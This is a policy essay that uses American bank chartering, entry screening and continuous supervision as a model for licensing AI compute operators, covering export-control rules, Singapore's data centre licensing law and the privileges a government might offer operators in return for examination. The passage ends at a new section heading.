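# Bank Chartering and Continuous Supervision as a Model for Licensing Compute Operators

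## Bank charters, supervision and the companies that run AI computing

A *charter* is the government permission that creates a bank and lets it operate, under conditions that last as long as the bank is open. In the United States, no company may take deposits from the public as a bank without one. After a bank opens, government examiners continue to review its books, systems and management, and the largest banks each have a dedicated team of examiners. This arrangement could serve as a model for licensing *compute operators*, the companies that run large clusters of AI chips for their own use or for customers. Published proposals for bank-style oversight of AI cover the developers who build the models, so extending them to compute operators requires a separate argument for each part of the bank model.

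### Permission, rules, oversight and penalties

A charter allows a bank to take deposits, make loans and handle payments, and can give it access to public privileges such as deposit insurance. It is a kind of *licence*, or permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Many licences are one-time licences, which an authority grants after reviewing the applicant once, with no regular examinations afterwards.

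*Regulation* means rules that bind every firm of a certain type, such as a minimum amount of shareholders' capital for each dollar of risky lending. *Supervision* means oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and use their judgment, beyond the written rules, to decide what a firm must change. *Enforcement* means legal penalties, such as an order to stop a practice, a fine, or the removal of an executive.

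Suppose a bank doubles its lending to property developers in a year. Its charter permits the loans and it meets the capital rule. As part of supervision, an examiner who reads the loan files may conclude that the managers cannot judge these borrowers, and may press the bank to slow down even though it has broken no rule. If the managers carry on and the practice is unsafe, the agency can move from supervision to enforcement by issuing a binding order.

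The border between the last two has never been sharp. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes that most supervisory communication is not legally binding but is meant to change what banks do, and usually does. He finds few parallels elsewhere in American administrative law. In *Clinical supervision*, a speech he gave as head of Britain's bank supervisor, Sam Woods (2026) contrasts the job with that of a factory or restaurant inspector, who visits occasionally to check compliance. Bank supervisors watch the whole firm continuously, and in some countries they have desks on its premises.

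Woods argues that banks get this treatment because the public relies on the bank itself. The deposits people pay with are debts of the bank, so the service cannot survive the company's failure. Tarullo argues that regulators want to limit the risk that a bank will fail but cannot measure that risk directly, so they set rules for substitutes such as capital. Because bank balance sheets are hard to read from outside and some of a bank's business can grow very fast, a bank can comply with these rules while defeating their purpose. Someone with access to its internal records therefore has to check.

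Tarullo's reason applies to computing better than Woods's does. Like a bank, a data centre is hard to assess from outside, and its customers can switch from harmless to dangerous work without moving any chips. The operator's solvency matters much less, because someone else can buy the chips if it goes bankrupt, and the AI-specific worry is what people run on them. An examiner of compute operators would therefore look for different things than a bank examiner does, even with identical legal powers. Woods notes that parts of the supervisory method have begun to spread to energy and water in Britain.

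Four kinds of American authority share the work:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks.
- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the parent companies of banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that have not joined.
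- State banking departments charter state banks and examine them alongside the responsible federal agency.

### How bank oversight began

In the early 19th century, American banks issued their own paper money. A banknote was a promise by the bank that printed it, and Woods recounts that its value rose and fell with that bank's health. The states granted the charters, so they had a reason to check that the issuers were sound. In 1829 New York passed an act introducing periodic checks of banks, including their capital levels. Woods regards the act as a recognisable forerunner of today's bank oversight around the world.

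The federal government entered bank chartering during the Civil War, when Congress wanted to finance the war and control private note issue. The National Bank Act of 1863 allowed the new OCC to charter national banks. To protect noteholders, each bank had to deposit US government bonds with the Treasury to match the notes it had in circulation.

The OCC's examiners could criticise banks widely but had little power to enforce their criticisms. If a bank broke the statute, the Comptroller could put it into receivership, which closed the bank and cut off credit to its borrowers. This penalty was too severe for most breaches, and the OCC often declined to use it. If a bank was reckless but had not broken the statute, the Comptroller had no legal remedy. Examiners relied on persuasion, and on the chance that a reckless bank would also be in technical breach of something. Tarullo's account of this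 period is relevant to any plan to license computing clusters, because a regulator whose only sanction is to withdraw the licence may seldom be able to justify using it.

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and the FDIC in 1933, after waves of bank failures. It gave the agencies power to issue cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and to impose civil fines in 1978. The written rules have also grown, to about half a dozen volumes of the federal code. Congress has never said how safe supervisors should try to make banks, and Tarullo thinks this helps explain why supervisors can be blamed for almost any bank failure.

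### Who runs the chips

The companies that run AI computing span several industries. *Hyperscalers* are very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that use some of their machines themselves and rent out the rest. *Neoclouds* are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best-known American example. Some AI developers run their own clusters, as Meta does to train its models. Other companies are landlords that own the building, the power connection and the cooling, while their tenants bring the chips.

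One cluster can involve several companies. A landlord may house machines that a neocloud owns, a developer may rent those machines to train a model, and the developer's customers may then use the model through a fourth company. A bank charter attaches to one legal entity that holds both the deposits and the loans, but a legislator licensing computing has to choose which company needs the licence, and each company knows different things. The landlord can meter the electricity but may not know what the tenants are computing. The neocloud knows who pays for the chips, but that customer may be a front for somebody else.

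A legal advisory on Mondaq (2026) warns data centre landlords against their old assumption that export law is their tenants' problem, because American export controls follow the chip and an operator can face liability over restricted hardware that a tenant or subtenant brought in. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported AI chips and then re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which relays reports from Bernama and Reuters.

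Figures from Singapore give a partial picture of how concentrated data centre capacity is. The country has more than 1.6 gigawatts in about 70 facilities, an average of about 23 megawatts each, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. In August 2026 the government awarded 200 megawatts of new capacity to four operators. The newspaper names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the firms large enough to fall under the country's new licensing law. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 have begun operations.

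These are counts of buildings, including ordinary data centres as well as those full of AI chips. A licensing authority would need to know how many separate companies control the machines, which the counts do not include. Governments may not have that number either. Johari said that Malaysia needs to know which operators and hyperscalers are behind each of its data centres, and he plans to require disclosure of electricity use and chip imports by law.

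### What governments now require of compute operators

American law reaches compute operators mainly through export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods abroad. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the main test. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries.

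The BIS limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chip speed, summed across all the chips involved. Based on published specifications, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit if the sites operate as a single pool.

The rule also requires the supplier to obtain information about how the foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the licence requirement applies to anyone who has the hardware, including a data centre operator that played no part in importing it, and that foreign sites run by American companies are not exempt.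 Operators that already serve the listed customers on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's lawyers therefore question whether BIS has the power to impose everything in the rule.

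The rule also applies only to data centres outside the United States, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes it. A company that builds a cluster of any size in Texas and rents it to American customers needs no licence under the rule.

Two earlier proposals would have covered domestic operators. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models on the service. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted customers from particular foreign jurisdictions. The Department of Commerce (2024) calls the checks a "Customer Identification Program",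 the name American banks use for the checks they make when someone opens an account. The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a March 2025 copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* and lists it as proposed but not final.

The second proposal was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in September. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or to acquire a very large cluster, within the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the cluster threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast internal links. Reaching that speed would take 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending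 on arithmetic precision, so only the largest sites would have qualified.

Companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Supervision includes the right to question a firm about its private plans, but the proposal gave BIS no power to make the firm change anything. The proposal rested mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS had not finalised the rule by then and does not appear to have done so since.

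No government appears to license AI clusters as such. Singapore comes closest with its Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation* describes two licences. The first covers data centres with at least 10 megawatts of computing load and cloud providers whose Singapore revenue averages at least S$100 million a year. Holders of this licence must maintain security and disaster-recovery plans and report incidents. The second licence starts at 3 megawatts and concerns energy efficiency.

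About two-thirds of Singapore's data centres will need a licence, although the two newspapers differ on whether that means the first licence alone or both together. Operators must be licensed by mid-2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*, and the government will update the detailed requirements as technology changes. The government can fine a company S$1 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, for failures of security, continuity or incident reporting.

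Like a bank charter, the Singaporean licence thus imposes duties that continue after the application is approved. The licence is meant to keep digital services running and limit the use of power, land and water. An operator could meet all these requirements while a customer used its chips to train a dangerous model.

An authority that wanted to prevent that would have to decide whether to screen a compute operator once, before it starts operating, or keep examining it for as long as it runs. At the start, the authority could check who owns a cluster, how many chips it contains, how well the owner guards them and which customers have signed up. Most of those facts can change within months, and the use of the chips can change overnight. Regular examination would catch some of the changes, but it would require a permanent staff of experts and official access to the private business of the operator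 and its customers.

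## The exchange of public privileges for government scrutiny

A bank charter brings public privileges that other companies lack, which gives banks a reason to accept constant examination. The *charter bargain* is the argument that these privileges justify the scrutiny. The state takes on part of a bank's risk, or lends the bank some of its own power, and in return its examiners may inspect the bank. Anyone who wants to examine compute operators must offer them something in return, or find a justification that does not depend on an exchange.

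### Moral hazard and harm to outsiders

Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers, up to a limit, if the bank fails. The Federal Reserve gives banks access to its payment systems and lends to them through its Discount Window when they are short of cash. Banks can also create money. When a bank lends a customer $100,000, it usually adds $100,000 to the customer's account. The customer can spend that balance, and nobody else's balance has fallen. Tarullo notes that banks create far more money this way than the Federal Reserve creates directly.

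Insurance and emergency loans weaken the discipline that creditors normally impose. Lenders to an ordinary company will charge more or stop lending if it starts taking too much risk. An insured depositor has little reason to do either, so a reckless bank can keep raising money cheaply. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for a firm taking more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. Very large banks may benefit even beyond the insurance limit, because their creditors expect the government to rescue them. Examiners do some of the checking that depositors would otherwise do.

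A separate justification for scrutiny is that bank failures harm people who had no dealings with the bank. Tarullo describes how the damage spreads. A failed bank may default on its debts to other banks. Depositors may run from banks that resemble it, as they did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. A troubled bank may also sell its securities quickly, which pushes down the value of similar securities held elsewhere. If many banks weaken at once, sound businesses cannot borrow and a recession gets worse. The bank's shareholders do not bear these costs, so they have no reason to consider them when deciding how much risk to take.

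Abolishing deposit insurance would remove much of the moral hazard in banking. The harm banks can do to outsiders would remain and might grow, since uninsured depositors run sooner. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that public authorities cannot give up the residual risk in the financial system, whatever they leave to private firms.

### Banks as public franchisees

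Some legal scholars think the bargain involves more than insurance. Menand (2021), in *Why Supervise Banks?*, argues that creating money is a public power that the state has outsourced. American legislators feared that elected politicians would abuse this power and that it would make a few unelected executives too strong, so they spread it across many private banks and let anyone who could meet the conditions apply for a charter. On this view, a supervisor resembles a franchisor checking its outlets. Money on the Left's *The People's Ledger with Saule Omarova* (2023) credits the law professors Robert Hockett and Saule Omarova with the same metaphor.

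Menand contrasts this with the "licensing model", which he finds in most current scholarship. This model treats banks as ordinary private lenders that are prone to runs. He objects that supervision is older than both federal deposit insurance and the Discount Window, so it cannot have begun as a remedy for the moral hazard they cause. He also thinks the licensing model cannot explain why Congress gave the agencies such wide discretion.

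*Money as Infrastructure* (Ricks, 2018) compares banks to utilities and places bank regulation within the law of infrastructure, which traditionally controls prices, restricts entry and requires companies to serve everyone. Menand and Ricks (2023) add that under the New Deal system, the government granted bank charters only where they were consistent with "public convenience and need".

Neither version fits compute operators well. Running chips is not a power of the state, so the government has not delegated a power that it could supervise as its own. Computing may well count as infrastructure, but a duty to serve everyone would conflict with a licence meant partly to make operators refuse dangerous customers.

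The argument from external harm transfers much more easily. A customer who rents chips to mount a cyberattack or train a dangerous model can injure people who have no contract with the operator, and the operator has already collected its fee. But harm to outsiders does not always call for examiners. As Tarullo points out, the Environmental Protection Agency can measure what a factory emits and compare it with a legal limit. Regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure or a cluster's risk of misuse that way, which is a reason to examine operators even if they receive no privileges.

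### What a government could offer compute operators

A government could still offer operators something they want in exchange for accepting examination. No published proposal appears to do this for compute operators, so the value of each possible privilege has to be worked out by analysis. The privilege would have to be worth more to the operator than examination costs it. The government would also have to be able to withdraw the privilege without causing so much damage that nobody would believe the threat.

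A faster grid connection would be valuable to any company whose chips are waiting for electricity. To offer one, a licensing authority would need the cooperation of the American utilities, regional grid operators and energy regulators that share decisions about connections. They do not appear to offer priority in return for inspection of AI work. The authority would also lose leverage once the site had power. It could no longer threaten to send the operator to the back of the queue, only to cut the power, which would close the data centre and interrupt service to every customer. The 19th-century Comptroller had the same problem with receivership, which meant closing the bank.

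Federal land is a weaker inducement, since most operators can buy or rent private land. It would appeal to them if the site already had power lines or permits. The government already leases land to private companies, and it could write inspection rights into a decades-long data centre lease. Evicting a tenant from a building full of chips would be drastic, so the lease would need smaller penalties, such as higher rent.

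States offer much of the tax relief available to data centres, but they compete with one another for the investment, so a state that required supervision in return might lose the project. At the federal level, Mayer Brown (2026) describes a 25 per cent tariff, announced in January 2026, on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States. The tariff as described does not cover chips for American customers, so a charter could not offer an exemption on them. If the government widened the tariff and exempted chartered operators, a chartered operator importing $1 billion of chips would save $250 million. The government could end the exemption for future imports without shutting down any machines, although the threat would mean little to an operator that had finished buying chips.

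Federal agencies already buy cloud computing and attach security conditions to the contracts. These contracts matter to the hyperscalers, but much less to a neocloud that rents all its chips to one AI developer. An agency can decline to renew a contract, but if its records and software are on one company's cloud, moving them may take years. The contract also covers only the service the agency buys, so Congress or the agencies would have to change procurement rules before examiners could look at machines serving other customers.

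Congress could also limit operators' liability for harm that their customers cause. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 similarly limited the liability of nuclear power operators, who are federally licensed and inspected. No federal statute appears to give compute operators an equivalent cap for damage done by models trained on their chips. The value of a cap would depend on whether courts would otherwise hold operators liable. A cap would also create moral hazard, because operators facing smaller damages would have less reason to check their customers. Congress could withdraw the cap for future harms without disrupting the operators' service.

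The last domestic candidate is *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law. A national charter frees banks from some state rules, but compute operators have no federal charter and so no such exemption. Laws about AI models mostly concern developers and the companies that use their products. An operator may care more about state rules on land, water and electricity, which Congress would find harder to override. Pre-emption is easier to withdraw than a grid connection, because an authority could remove it from one offending firm and leave its competitors covered.

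### Trusted status for chip exports

The American government has tried one bargain of this kind with data centres abroad. A *validated end user* is an approved foreign site that can receive controlled American goods under a general authorisation, so its suppliers need no separate licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In 2024 the Bureau extended the programme to data centres through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which describes them as "preapproved trusted end users".

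In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask a data centre to accept on-site compliance reviews, commit to extensive physical and digital security, and file regular reports. The regulations would name each approved site. The bureau's vetting terms also covered the applicant's record or plans on security and export compliance, and its ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies. This came close to a charter, with screening at entry and inspection afterwards. However, the reviews concerned compliance with export conditions, while a bank examiner can question any aspect of how a firm is run.

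In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, split the status into two types. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain one "universal" authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while other companies could obtain a "national" one for specified locations. A single approval was very valuable because the rule would otherwise have required licences across most of the world.

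BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that this announcement was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. BIS rescinded it in November 2026, and Holland & Knight lists the data centre authorisation among the provisions removed.

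The replacement requires less of American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips destined for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. To use the exemption, the exporter or other party transferring the chips must file reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American hyperscaler building in Malaysia thus gets the privilege because of its nationality, without accepting inspectors. The United Arab Emirates has a separate exception for preapproved entities, which is closer to the 2024 approach.

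The government can withdraw trusted status, as it did with foreign-owned chip factories in China. GovConExec's *BIS Ends Export Loophole Allowing Semiconductor Tech Shipments to China Without License* reports that BIS ended the factories' status with 120 days' notice. Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post on the blog of Introl, a vendor. This kind of withdrawal affects new shipments but leaves installed machines running, so a government can threaten it more credibly than it can threaten to cut the power.

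The privilege has two weaknesses as the basis for a charter. It offers nothing to a company that builds only in the United States. Its terms also changed repeatedly between 2024 and 2026, and a company may hesitate to admit permanent examiners in exchange for a benefit that the next administration could abolish. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a newer scheme, the American AI Exports Program, offers approved groups of companies faster licence reviews and priority access to federal credit. The government could add examination to those terms, but the requirement would still cover only companies that want to export.

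### Two companies and the same offer

Suppose a neocloud has ordered 20,000 chips, but its utility will need three years to supply power. If the company could rent out each chip at $2 an hour around the clock, every year of delay would cost it about $350 million in revenue. Now suppose the government offers a connection within one year if the company accepts a charter and regular examination. Even if examination cost $10 million a year, the company would probably sign. It would have less reason to cooperate once the site had power, so the government might release half the electricity at the start and the rest after two years of satisfactory examinations.

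Now suppose the government makes the same offer to a hyperscaler with 500,000 chips, its own power contracts and plenty of cash. It already qualifies for the export exemption because its headquarters are in the United States. The company declines. Examiners then watch only the smaller cluster, and any customer who dislikes examination can rent from the hyperscaler. The neocloud also bears the cost of examination, which its biggest competitor avoids.

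A bank cannot avoid supervision by giving up public privileges, as a hyperscaler could, because the law forbids it to take deposits without a charter. This prohibition makes bank supervision universal, while the privileges make it easier to accept.

### A ban without a bargain

Congress could back a compute charter with the same kind of prohibition. It could forbid anyone to run a cluster above a certain size without a licence, and make examination a condition of holding one. Hyperscalers would then need permission to operate at that scale, whatever else they already had. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a similar prohibition for developers.

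Operators would receive nothing in return and would have every reason to lobby against the bill. Even popular bills can stall. Introl reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, by 369 votes to 22, yet it has not become law. BIS issued its November rule without it. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, and reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Even this rule relies partly on a privilege, access to future American chips, which foreign data centres risk losing if they fail to obtain the required licence for existing customers.

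A ban would also put examiners on weaker legal ground than bank examiners. Menand argues that banks may not be entitled to the same procedural protections as other businesses, because they exercise a public power on agreed terms. A compute operator could reply that it exercises no such power and ask for published standards, a formal hearing and court review before it had to change anything. Supervision would then drift towards enforcing written rules. Banks already make similar complaints, despite their privileges. Menand thinks supervision lost support partly because banking groups expanded into businesses that the government has no special role in running. A hyperscaler that also sells advertising or groceries would raise the same problem from the start.

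These objections do not rule out a ban. Wills lists aviation and nuclear power among the industries that governments already supervise, and neither creates money. Congress would need to specify the examiners' powers in the statute, including access to records and the authority to order changes before any harm occurs. It could also combine the ban with a privilege, as it did for nuclear power, by requiring every large operator to hold a licence and limiting the liability of those that comply. The liability limit might reduce the industry's opposition, but examiners would then have to watch more closely how operators chose their customers.

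## How a new bank is screened and conditionally approved

A new American bank usually needs two approvals before it can open. The OCC or a state banking department grants the charter, and the FDIC decides separately whether to insure the deposits. The founders, whom regulators call organisers, can apply for both on one form, but either agency can refuse. For about its first three years, the bank is called *de novo* and must meet extra conditions.

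### The application

Organisers normally meet staff from both agencies before filing. They can also send the FDIC a draft insurance application. The FDIC aims to review drafts within 60 days, and the OCC has no equivalent process, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FDIC announces new review process for deposit insurance applications* (2026).

The main document is a business plan for the first three years. The FDIC's *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2025), a handbook for organisers, asks them to describe the bank's products, target market, managers, controls and computer systems, and to include quarterly financial projections. Organisers must also show how the projections would change if interest rates moved unfavourably or costs were higher than planned.

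The FDIC sets no minimum dollar amount of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. It expects a new bank to start with enough to keep core capital at no less than 8 per cent of assets for three years without having to raise more. A bank that plans to reach $300 million in assets therefore needs at least $24 million, plus enough to cover its early losses.

Organisers, proposed directors, senior executives and anyone buying 10 per cent or more of the shares submit fingerprints and a report on their careers and finances, which the agencies use for background checks. The FDIC expects at least five directors, most of them independent, and a chief executive with senior experience at a comparable institution. It has found it difficult to approve people whose decisions contributed to a bank failure or whose unpaid debts caused losses to insured banks.

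The FDIC must then consider seven factors set by statute:

- the bank's financial history and condition
- its capital
- its earnings prospects
- the character and fitness of its managers
- the risk it poses to the deposit insurance fund
- the needs of the community it will serve
- whether its legal powers are consistent with the insurance statute

An examiner questions the organisers and directors about the plan and may ask local bankers whether its market assumptions are realistic. The FDIC case manager who handles the application later oversees the bank, so the same official can compare its conduct with its promises.

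A licensing authority for compute operators could copy the checks on owners and managers almost unchanged. Applicants' business plans would need to forecast chips, electricity and customers instead of loans and deposits.

### Approval in stages

The OCC first gives a successful applicant *preliminary conditional approval*. The organisers can then raise the capital, hire staff and build the bank's systems. The OCC can modify, suspend or rescind this approval until it grants the final one. Under the OCC's *Standard Requirements*, organisers also need its written consent to any significant change during this period.

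The FDIC adopted a similar sequence for applications received after 15 August 2026. Davis Polk sets out the timetable:

1. Within three business days, the FDIC acknowledges the application.
2. Within 30 days, its staff check whether the application is complete and start background checks on directors and senior executives.
3. Within 90 days, they interview the organisers.
4. Within 120 days, the FDIC issues a *contingent authorisation*, if the application merits one, with a list of conditions to meet before opening.
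5. Within the next 12 months, it reviews the remaining contracts, policies and appointments and makes a final decision.

Examiners inspect the bank about 30 days before its planned opening, and it must open within 18 months of the contingent authorisation. The FDIC says the first stage gives organisers an answer before they spend heavily on staff and infrastructure. Davis Polk stresses that a contingent authorisation does not guarantee final approval and that the FDIC has not relaxed its review of the statutory factors. The firm is also unsure what will happen to applicants who do not qualify within 120 days. The OCC returns incomplete applications and denies those that do not meet its requirements.

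An early decision would be even more useful for a data centre than for a bank. The FDIC warns organisers against buying fixed assets or signing binding leases before approval, but a compute operator may have to commit to chips and electricity years ahead. If the authority waited until the data centre was built and equipped, it would be under heavy pressure to approve it. Rejecting an unsuitable owner or a weak security plan before construction would waste much less money. The 18-month deadline would have to be longer for a site that must wait three years for power.

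### Conditions after opening

Once a bank has final approval, it must for the first three years keep its capital at the 8 per cent minimum and have an independent accountant audit its financial statements annually. The OCC can also block new directors and officers of a national bank for two years after it opens.

The bank charter condition most useful for a compute licence covers changes of plan. The OCC (2003) requires every newly chartered bank to give at least 60 days' written notice before it departs significantly from its business plan or operations, and then to wait for the OCC to state in writing that it does not object. Significant departures include starting to lend to borrowers with poor credit, entering an untested market, or moving from small-business loans to large property projects. The OCC justifies the condition on the grounds that new banks are vulnerable, but the standard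 wording contains no expiry date.

A bank needs consent if it plans to expand a product substantially. If it follows its plan but attracts more customers than expected, the OCC does not treat the growth alone as a significant departure, though examiners may still conclude that the bank's controls have become too weak for its size. The FDIC's handbook, by contrast, lists growth well above or below projections as a possible major deviation.

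A bank that goes ahead without consent violates a written condition of its charter, and the OCC can fine it or take other formal action without closing it.

### How many new banks apply

Few groups tried to start national banks after the financial crisis. The OCC received an average of fewer than four charter applications a year from 2011 to 2014, and in some years it received none (OCC, 2026). In the 18 months to August 2026 it received 40, and the first full-service national bank in five years opened.

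Many of the new applicants are not conventional banks. PYMNTS's *The Crypto Charter Scorecard* (2026) counts 14 applications focused on digital assets in 2025 and about half a dozen more by March 2026. The rise in applications has strained the OCC. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns that the backlog, limited staff and the 2028 election cycle could make later approvals harder to get.

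The FDIC's *Transparency & Accountability* page shows how long insurance applications took under the old procedure. In the year to April 2026, the agency approved 14 applications, denied none and recorded two withdrawals. The median time from first receipt was 195 days, but the average was 309, which suggests that a few applications took much longer than the rest. The average was only 136 days from the date an application was substantially complete, so much of the delay came before that point.

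Applicants can fail without being denied. The FDIC may let an applicant withdraw when the agency cannot resolve the statutory factors favourably, and some groups presumably give up after the first meetings. In June 2026, the OCC said it would start publishing its denials (Hill, 2026, *OCC Warns Charter Hopefuls Against Incomplete Applications*).

Besides raising capital, organisers pay for feasibility studies, any lawyers or consultants they use, and managers who must be ready before the bank earns anything. The FDIC handbook gives no dollar figure for these costs, which vary with the bank's size and complexity.

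### The dispute over trust charters

Some recent applicants want to become *national trust banks*, a limited type of national bank. Trust companies traditionally do *fiduciary* work, such as managing a client's investments under a legal duty to put the client first. In March 2026 the OCC amended its chartering rule to confirm that national trust banks may also do non-fiduciary work. Crypto companies want the charter so they can offer services such as *custody*, the safekeeping of customers' assets.

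The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group for small banks, sued the OCC on 2 October 2026. The National Law Review's *ICBA Sues OCC Over Crypto National Trust Bank Charters* describes how each side reads a 1978 provision that lets the OCC limit a national bank to the operations of a "trust company and activities related thereto". The ICBA argues that a trust bank must exercise fiduciary powers, and that the OCC has invented a type of bank that neither exercises them nor takes deposits. The OCC replies that Congress used "trust company" and "fiduciary" in different places and meant different things by them. According to the complaint, the agency has approved 21 trust charters under the current administration, at least 13 of them involving crypto companies.

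The OCC also relies on past practice, saying in its explanation of the rule that national trust banks often do non-fiduciary custody work and hold nearly $2 trillion in custody or safekeeping accounts. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, add that trust banks commonly waive certain fiduciary duties, which can make it hard to tell when a bank is acting as a fiduciary. The case was still pending in late November, and the rule and the existing charters remain in force. Davis Polk's *OCC clarifies scope of activities permissible for national trust banks* notes that the rule leaves open whether a trust bank must do a minimum amount of fiduciary work.

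The ICBA's complaint is partly about competition. It objects that crypto companies can obtain a federal charter without meeting the requirements for insured banks. If a compute licence carried valuable privileges, operators could bring similar lawsuits when they thought a rival had obtained one on easier terms. Congress could reduce that risk by defining precisely which activities require the licence.

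### A neocloud that outgrows its application

Suppose a neocloud applies to run a 100-megawatt cluster for three named customers, and a licensing authority reviews the application much as the agencies review a bank's. The staff find that one customer is a reseller that will rent the machines to others, so they approve the cluster on condition that the reseller identifies its own customers. They reject the proposed head of security, who has never protected a large site, and the company finds a better candidate. Before the cluster opens, inspectors visit to check the chips and locks.

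Fourteen months later, the company leases another 300 megawatts in a different state and signs up a tenant whose owners it cannot identify. The entry review could not have caught this, even with honest answers from the managers, because the company had no plans for a second site when it applied and the tenant had not yet approached it.

A change-of-plan condition would give the authority a second chance. The lease would quadruple the company's capacity, and because this growth is planned, it would require notice even under the OCC's narrower test. A condition copied directly from banking might not cover the new tenant, however, because banks take on new depositors and borrowers every day without asking permission. A compute licence would need its own triggers. For example, the operator might have to seek consent before giving a new customer more than 10 per cent of its capacity or serving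 any customer whose owners it could not verify.

The authority could approve the new site but bar the tenant until the company had identified the tenant's owners. The OCC has a model letter for this kind of compromise, *Conditional No Objection to Significant Deviation*. If the company let the tenant in anyway, the authority could fine it and leave the first site running.

Sixty days is a long delay in a business where a customer can start renting chips almost at once, but the authority could shorten it by approving categories of customer in advance. It should also keep the condition in force for as long as the operator holds the licence. Most of the FDIC's special conditions end after three years, when a bank should have become more stable, but a compute operator may be more dangerous in its fourth year because it has more chips.

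The condition would not cover every dangerous change. One of the original customers could switch from running a chatbot to training a model for cyberattacks, under the same contract and on the same machines. The company would have nothing to report and might not know. It could also hide the new tenant, and the authority would find out only if someone inspected the company's records.

### Does screening keep competitors out?

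Entry screening can protect the companies already in a market. The OCC says the decline in new charters made banking less competitive, and Comptroller Jonathan Gould accuses earlier regulators of signalling that new applicants "need not apply". Applications rose sharply after the agencies became more welcoming, although the FDIC's statutory factors stayed the same. The increase supports Gould's view that official attitudes matter, but the total includes trust banks, so it is a poor measure of how many people want to start ordinary banks.

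Screening probably doesn't fully explain the decline in applications. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reports research suggesting that the decline began well before the 2008 crisis. This evidence suggests that even sharp deregulation would not bring applications back to their earlier level. Screening may also stop an unfit owner from putting insured deposits at risk, a benefit that the count of new banks does not measure.

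For compute operators, delay would probably cost more than paperwork. A company with 20,000 idle chips that could each earn $2 an hour would lose about $190 million in revenue over the FDIC's median of 195 days. But if the authority reviewed the application while the company was still waiting for electricity, the review might cause no delay. A predictable deadline would therefore help a new entrant more than a shorter form.

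The bigger threat to competition is that Congress might exempt companies that already run large clusters. Newcomers would then face a review that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had avoided. Banking offers a precedent for including existing companies. When an existing institution converts to a national charter, the OCC considers its condition and plans and decides case by case whether to impose the change-of-plan condition. A compute authority could give existing operators a temporary licence and review them in turn, starting with the largest.

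## What bank examiners do after the charter is granted

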